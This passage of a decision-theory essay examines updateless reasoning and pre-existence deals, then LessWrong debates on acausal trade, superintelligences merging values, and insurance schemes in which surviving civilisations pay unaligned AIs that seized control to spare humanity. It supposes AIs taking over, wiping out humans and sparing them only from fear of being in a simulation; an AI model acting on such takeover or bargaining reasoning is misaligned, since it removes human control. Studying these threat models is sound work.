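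Selfish agents also have trouble keeping promises they made before they knew who they were. In *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, Armstrong (2011) considers a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Before she knows which room she is in, a selfish agent would promise to pay up to $2/3 for it. If she then learns that she is in Room 1, she will pay only up to $1/2, because on tails she now cares only about the person in her room, whereas before she averaged over the people in both. Armstrong says that the news has changed her utility as well as her information, and that others might exploit the change to take her money. An agent that has held V from its first moment never undergoes this change, so there is nothing to exploit.

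### How much to forget

*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) offers a partial answer to Dai's question about 1+1=2. Before choosing a policy, an agent should use any information that the predictor keeps fixed when it considers what the agent would have done. Suppose two bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and they match with probability 75%. The predictor asks the agent for $1 if the second bit is 0, and gives it $2 if the second bit is 1 and the agent would have paid had it been 0. Always paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. Paying only when the first bit is 1 is worth 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625. Looking at the first bit therefore helps, but only if the predictor keeps that bit the same when it imagines the second bit being 0.

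Demski and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a mugging with a biased coin, in which Omega asks for $10 on heads and offers $100 on tails. The agent first sees some practice tosses. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay.

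The possible cases in a pre-existence deal differ in who exists, so the parties can keep their arithmetic and set aside only the fact of their own existence. The paperclip problem is harder because it involves imagining that a digit of pi is different. *Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that the digit cannot be changed cleanly, since a false digit would conflict with the rest of the mathematics that an advanced agent uses.

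An agent may also have to decide how long to keep paying. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski imagines Omega returning every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 every week. A standard updateless agent pays forever. But if its prior gave a 50% chance to a world where lizards richly reward agents for updating, it might refuse such deals on Earth for the sake of the lizards' rewards, however sure it later became that it was on Earth. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless reasoning, sees a basic trade-off. Learning helps an agent deal with the world it is in, but an agent that acts on what it learns can lose the benefits of a commitment.

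Demski suggests treating the choice as a bargain between possible worlds, which might limit how much an agent gives up. In his example, Omega comes five times, and the agent starts with $500 and maximises the product of its final wealth on heads and its final wealth on tails.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
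| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent on tails should pay twice, assuming each side would have nothing without an agreement. If each side would instead keep its $500, the agent on tails can only lose by bargaining and should never pay. Demski himself says that the side that benefits has nothing to offer the side that pays, and he imagines the payments as part of a larger bargain. An agent asked to honour a pre-existence deal is in the same position as the agent on tails.

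The original proposal, *Open-minded updatelessness*, concerns agents that have not considered some possibilities. When such an agent thinks of a new one, it works out what prior it should have had at the start and follows the policy that now looks best judged by that prior. The starting point can be hypothetical, which might appeal to a defender of the pre-existence deal. But the proposal doesn't specify which prior to use, or whether that prior should treat the agent's own existence as uncertain.

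Changing the prior in this way can also make an agent easy to exploit. *Open-minded updatelessness* gives the example of Alice, who is driving straight at another car and plans not to swerve, because she expects the other driver to predict this and swerve first. The other driver keeps going, and she realises for the first time that some drivers never swerve. If she decides that such drivers are common enough, she swerves. An ordinary driver who foresees this can keep going to make her think of that possibility. An agent that honoured a deal with all possible agents might be open to a similar trick. Someone could describe possible agents it had never considered, whose values closely resemble the speaker's, and ask it to start serving them.

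## Related cases: creation by a predictor, a universal moral law, and insurance against AI takeover

In Armstrong's V′ case, chance determined which of two possible people would exist, regardless of what either would choose. The 2011 LessWrong essay *You're in Newcomb's Box* describes an agent that exists because someone expected it to make a particular choice.

### Prometheus and Azathoth

Omega shows you two boxes, each containing $100, and lets you take both or only box B. It then tells you that a god called Prometheus created you. Prometheus looked through blueprints for human embryos and created only those he expected to grow into people who would take only box B. His predictions were very good but not perfect. Taking one box costs you $100, but if you were the sort of person who takes both, you would probably not exist.

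The essay gives no figures, but suppose Prometheus is right 99% of the time, you value your existence at E dollars, and you value a world without you at zero. A policy of taking one box is then worth 0.99 × (E + 100), and taking both is worth 0.01 × (E + 200). Taking one box is worth more whenever E is above about −$99, so an updateless agent takes one box unless it would much rather not exist.

The profit argument favours taking both boxes, because you already exist when Omega speaks and the second box adds $100. You also never had a chance to become someone who takes one box, since Prometheus judged your blueprint before you existed. Still, the updateless argument for taking one box is stronger than the one for serving V′. Prometheus made a real prediction about you, and you exist because of it, whereas serving V′ has no such connection to your existence and depends on what another possible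 person would have done.

The essay then puts evolution, nicknamed Azathoth, in Prometheus's place. You exist because your ancestors had children. If you would take one box for Prometheus, it seems you should also have as many children as you can, even through cheating or violence. The essay's author found this conclusion repugnant and asked readers to refute the argument.

Some replied that they already existed. One commenter imagined Prometheus creating only people he expected to choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. If Prometheus predicted correctly 99.99% of the time, about 10,000 people would choose mutilation for every one who took the money. The commenter would still take the money, because he already knew which sort of person he was.

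Another commenter considered a predictor that puts $1,000,000 in box B only if your parents took one box when they faced the same choice. The other box holds $1,000. If you have a 95% chance of choosing as your parents did, taking one box seems to be worth $950,000 and taking both only $51,000. But in this version you exist only because your parents took one box, so box B is certainly full and you can take the extra $1,000 as well. The essay's author answered that the same reasoning would have you take both boxes in any Newcomb problem with transparent boxes. An updateless agent would reject the reasoning there too, so it mostly persuades people who already think an agent should use everything it knows.

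A better reply is that evolution has no foresight and contains no computation resembling your decision, so choosing not to have children does not make it less likely that you were born. One commenter compared this to the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both cancer and an urge to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless, so giving it up does not prevent cancer. An agent can accept this and still take one box in the Prometheus problem.

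The essay's author objected that a predictor doesn't have to be a mind. Omega might fill the box according to what the most similar past player chose, and taking one box would still seem right. The argument therefore depends on how closely your decision matches the ones that led to your birth. Another commenter pointed out that your ancestors knew nothing about trading with evolution, so natural selection could not have favoured people who kept their side of such a trade. The argument might work on an imaginary planet where conditions had barely changed over an enormous number of generations.

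### A compromise among all possible agents

Prometheus judges each blueprint separately. In a LessWrong discussion in 2009, eight years before Armstrong's post on insurance, Wei Dai considered a bargain among everyone. Nesov had remarked that possible worlds can trade with each other, and Dai asked whether this meant that "all sufficiently intelligent and reflective agents across all possible worlds" should adopt one compromise set of preferences. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed* quotes Dai's comment.

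Dai started with two agents in the same world who know each other's source code. If both adopt a common set of preferences, they in effect cooperate, as the psychological twins did. Two agents in different possible worlds could do the same if each had identified the other. Repeating this, or making one global trade, would give every agent the same preferences. Dai added that these shared preferences might not take the form of a utility function whose expected value the agents maximise.

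Nesov agreed, and thought humans might benefit. An AI that wanted only paperclips might wipe out humanity and then realise that humans could have built an AI that shared their values. It would use part of its resources to restore humanity if that other AI would have made paperclips in return. Someone objected that human values would count for almost nothing among all the values an agent could have. Nesov replied that an agent needs to help only those who would have helped it, roughly in proportion to how likely they were to exist.

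Dai then asked what rule would produce the compromise, and whether it had to be obvious enough for everyone to adopt without discussion. Treutlein later treated a version of this question as a bargaining problem between parties unsure of each other's values and circumstances. In his model, though, the agents exist somewhere in a large universe. If the human-friendly AI exists nowhere, Nesov's paperclip maximiser loses paperclips by restoring humanity and gets none in return.

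The blogger Scott Alexander took the idea further in *The Hour I First Believed*, a partly joking post for April Fools' Day 2018. He assumes that every logically coherent universe exists, and that civilisations in these universes create superintelligences able to predict one another. They could then trade acausally. For example, a superintelligence that wants paperclips might spare a primitive civilisation if another that cares about sentient beings makes paperclips from an uninhabited star.

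Merging their goals would be more efficient for AIs than arranging each favour separately. Alexander calls such a merger a values handshake. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips has a 60% chance of winning a war against one that wants thumbtacks. Both could avoid the war by rewriting themselves to pursue a 60-40 mixture of the two goals. Alexander expects superintelligences across all universes to join a similar pact and pursue an average of their values.

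A pact like this might give the weak less weight than the strong. Alexander gets from there to a moral law through counterfactual mugging, with God in Omega's place. He imagines a poor person telling a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich, and that the poor one would have given to charity had their positions been reversed. Someone who would pay God might also give to charity here. Strong superintelligences might likewise give the weak more weight, so that they would have done better had they been weak. The pact would then maximise the total utility of everyone willing to join, which is what utilitarians think morality requires.

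The trades pass Armstrong's test if every party exists and gains from its current position. Giving weaker parties more weight fails the test, because a superintelligence that knows it is strong only loses by it. An agent may not benefit even before it knows whether it will be strong or weak. Suppose the two are equally likely, and each party's share of the resources equals its weight. The agent then gets half the resources on average under either a 60-40 or a 50-50 split. The equal split is better only if extra resources matter less to those who already have a lot. That is usually true of people and money, but not of an AI that values every paperclip equally.

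Issawiki raises several further problems. An AI that starts with CDT might become something other than an updateless agent and never join the pact, and some superintelligences might merge values only with each other. It is also unclear whose values count. If every being's values count, those that reproduce fastest get the largest share. If each universe's superintelligence counts equally, the total includes some whose values never gave them a chance of being powerful. And if most civilisations fail to give their AIs the values they intended, the pact will combine the mistaken values. The resulting moral law might look alien to humans, although Alexander expects that following it would require little more of them than being good.

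### Rawls, Gauthier and hypothetical consent

Alexander says that counterfactual mugging takes us most of the way to Rawls's veil of ignorance. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls's parties do not know their class, their talents or their idea of a good life, but they do know that they exist. Rawls declined to imagine an assembly of everyone who could ever live, because he thought the idea would no longer guide intuition usefully. His parties also have no basis for assigning probabilities to the positions they might occupy, so they choose principles that protect the worst off. A pre-existence deal requires parties who do not know whether they will exist but can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes.

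People have applied a veil in different ways. According to Issawiki, Dai used this kind of reasoning to suggest caring less about wasting vast cosmic resources, while Holden Karnofsky, who worked on how to prioritise charitable giving, used it to give more weight to views that emphasise the long term.

In David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), bargainers know who they are, what they want and what they can do, rather than choosing behind a veil of ignorance. Each must gain compared with having no agreement. In the two-agent model with q = 0.1, such a bargainer would accept ordinary acausal trade and refuse the pre-existence deal. Gauthier also argued that people benefit from becoming disposed to keep agreements with others who share that disposition, because people can partly tell who will cooperate. Armstrong accepts that agents can gain by changing themselves in this way, but they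 can do so only once they exist.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when you did not know its value. On Tuesday you learn that it is worth far more. The fact that you would have agreed on Monday does not entitle anyone to make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Armstrong's agent is in much the same position once it knows it exists.

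Rawls answered this kind of objection by saying that the imagined agreement matters because it expresses conditions of fairness that people already accept, or would accept on reflection. That could give an agent a moral reason to serve others, but only if the agent cares about fairness, and a possible agent might not. An updateless agent could keep the deal without a contract or a concern for fairness.

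### Insurance against AI takeover

An agent might also seek insurance against a disaster that could happen once it exists. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) considers AIs that take control from the civilisations that built them. In worlds where humans keep control, they could simulate AIs that have just taken over and reward those that spare humanity. Matolcsi suggests a reward of ten planets for leaving people on Earth alone. An AI that can't tell whether it is in a simulation then has a reason to spare real people.

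In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, argued that the simulations add nothing. He thought what mattered was whether surviving civilisations had enough resources to pay the AIs and would want to. Those most like us might survive in very few quantum branches. If survival required 75 even-odds quantum events to go differently, there would be about 4 × 10²² lost branches for each surviving one. Even with everything they had, the survivors could not buy one star for each lost branch. More distantly related survivors might be more common, but they would have many more lost civilisations to choose from.

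Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed an insurance pool. He imagined three planets, each with an independent 50% chance of an AI takeover. If the people on any planet keep control, they pay the AIs on the other planets to spare the inhabitants there. Everyone then survives unless all three planets lose control, which raises each planet's chance of survival from 50% to 87.5%. If each planet instead had an 85% chance of takeover, the pool would raise that chance from 15% to about 39%.

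Soares replied that competent civilisations would first think harder about their odds. In his analogy, a cancer insurance pool wouldn't admit a lifelong smoker with a tumour "the size of a grapefruit", even if he argued that everyone would have accepted him before learning who was ill. Greenblatt answered that people would want to join the pool at age 10, before any of them had started smoking. He compared the planets' problem to a counterfactual mugging over a digit of pi that anyone could look up. Suppose each planet could find out whether its risk was 99.99999% or 0.0000001%. While they all still thought their risk was 50%, they would all rather make the deal than find out first. Armstrong's advice about 17×19 was to do the calculation before committing, but doing so here would make the insurance impossible.

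Soares thought that some competent civilisations would pay to rescue branches where their own history had gone wrong, and he didn't think this depended on commitments made in ignorance. He compared their choice to Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues you from the desert only if he predicts that you will pay him once you reach town. Soares would pay at the cash machine because, when he imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert. In his view, these civilisations would likewise picture the branches without marking any one as the real one, and would prefer the picture in which everyone lives.

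Soares objected to the terms. He thought an offer like Greenblatt's rewards a civilisation for choosing without relying on a particular fact, so the civilisation should compare the reward with what it could gain by using that fact. It may lose little by ignoring a late digit of pi, but if it ignores how competent it is, it gives up some of the reasoning it would use to judge the deal. Soares compared the offer to a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print. He thought a competent civilisation would find better insurance elsewhere, for example by paying AIs that a few of its own rogue members might have launched.

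Greenblatt replied that the pool could consist of civilisations that looked about as competent as ours before anyone knew the outcome, so it did not need to trick more competent ones into joining. He took Soares to put the risk of takeover at about 85%. Greenblatt thought that even in the worst tenth of the cases where we lose control, more than 0.1% of similar civilisations should keep it, which would be enough to rescue the rest. His own estimate of the risk was about 35%, and he guessed that 30% of similar civilisations would keep control in the worst tenth of cases. He said he had not thought about these figures very carefully.

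Soares restated the offer with illustrative numbers. If one civilisation in a thousand survives, each survivor spends a millionth of its resources, and the AIs charge a thousand times the basic price, each lost civilisation would get about a trillionth of a universe. He doubted this would be enough to matter. Failures might be so correlated that nearly every civilisation in the pool failed together, and other bidders might offer the AIs more. Alien survivors might also misjudge what humans wanted and buy something many humans would not survive. Correlated failure is especially serious for insurance, because if Greenblatt's three planets always shared the same fate, the pool would save nobody.

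### Payers that might never exist

A third commenter, James Faville, pointed out that present-day humans could not provide these resources themselves. An AI that shared their values would have to do so, and it will never exist if humans fail to build it. Faville argued that agents could still trade with such an AI by discounting its resources by the chance that it would come to exist. That chance, judged before they knew the outcome, might be nearer 15% than Soares's one in 2⁷⁵. An agent open to such partners can choose among more deals, and a partner that badly wants to avoid disaster may offer generous terms. The agent risks giving up resources for nothing, so the partner has to offer enough to cover that risk, as Omega does in counterfactual mugging.

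Faville accepted that buyers of insurance might prefer partners that exist, because they want protection they can count on. He thought the parties could use all the physical facts about a civilisation's history while ignoring some of the logical facts that determine whether such a civilisation succeeds. He guessed there was a 30% chance that some kind of insurance would let humanity survive an AI takeover to a substantial extent, if no easier way of surviving was available.

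Armstrong's test gives a different result for insurance against AI takeover than for pre-existence deals, because the buyers exist before they learn what will happen to them. A civilisation that thinks it might lose control can gain now by becoming one that would pay if it kept control, just as an agent can prepare for a counterfactual mugging before the coin lands. It gains only if others can predict whether it would have paid and will protect it in return. It also needs some way to ensure that it will pay.

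Matolcsi worried about that last condition. Once he was safe, he might no longer want to give up planets, so he wanted to commit his future self in advance. Dai doubted that anyone today could bind people so far in the future. He compared such a commitment to a child's promise to spend any later fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult probably would keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of the fortune on toys. Dai answered that the same fraction might matter more to future utilitarians, because extra resources would not have diminishing value for them, whereas extra money usually does for people now. Greenblatt thought commitments were mostly unnecessary, as long as survivors made good decisions later. Dai also said that he no longer fully endorsed updateless decision theory, and that if his future self followed something like it, he would do so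 because he thought it right, not because of an earlier commitment.

An AI that makes the payments would face much the same problem as Armstrong's agent. If it comes into existence knowing that its makers kept control, it gains nothing by paying for insurance against their losing control. But its makers could have gained by designing it to pay, because they existed before anyone knew the outcome. No one could similarly gain by designing an agent that honours a deal made before anyone existed.
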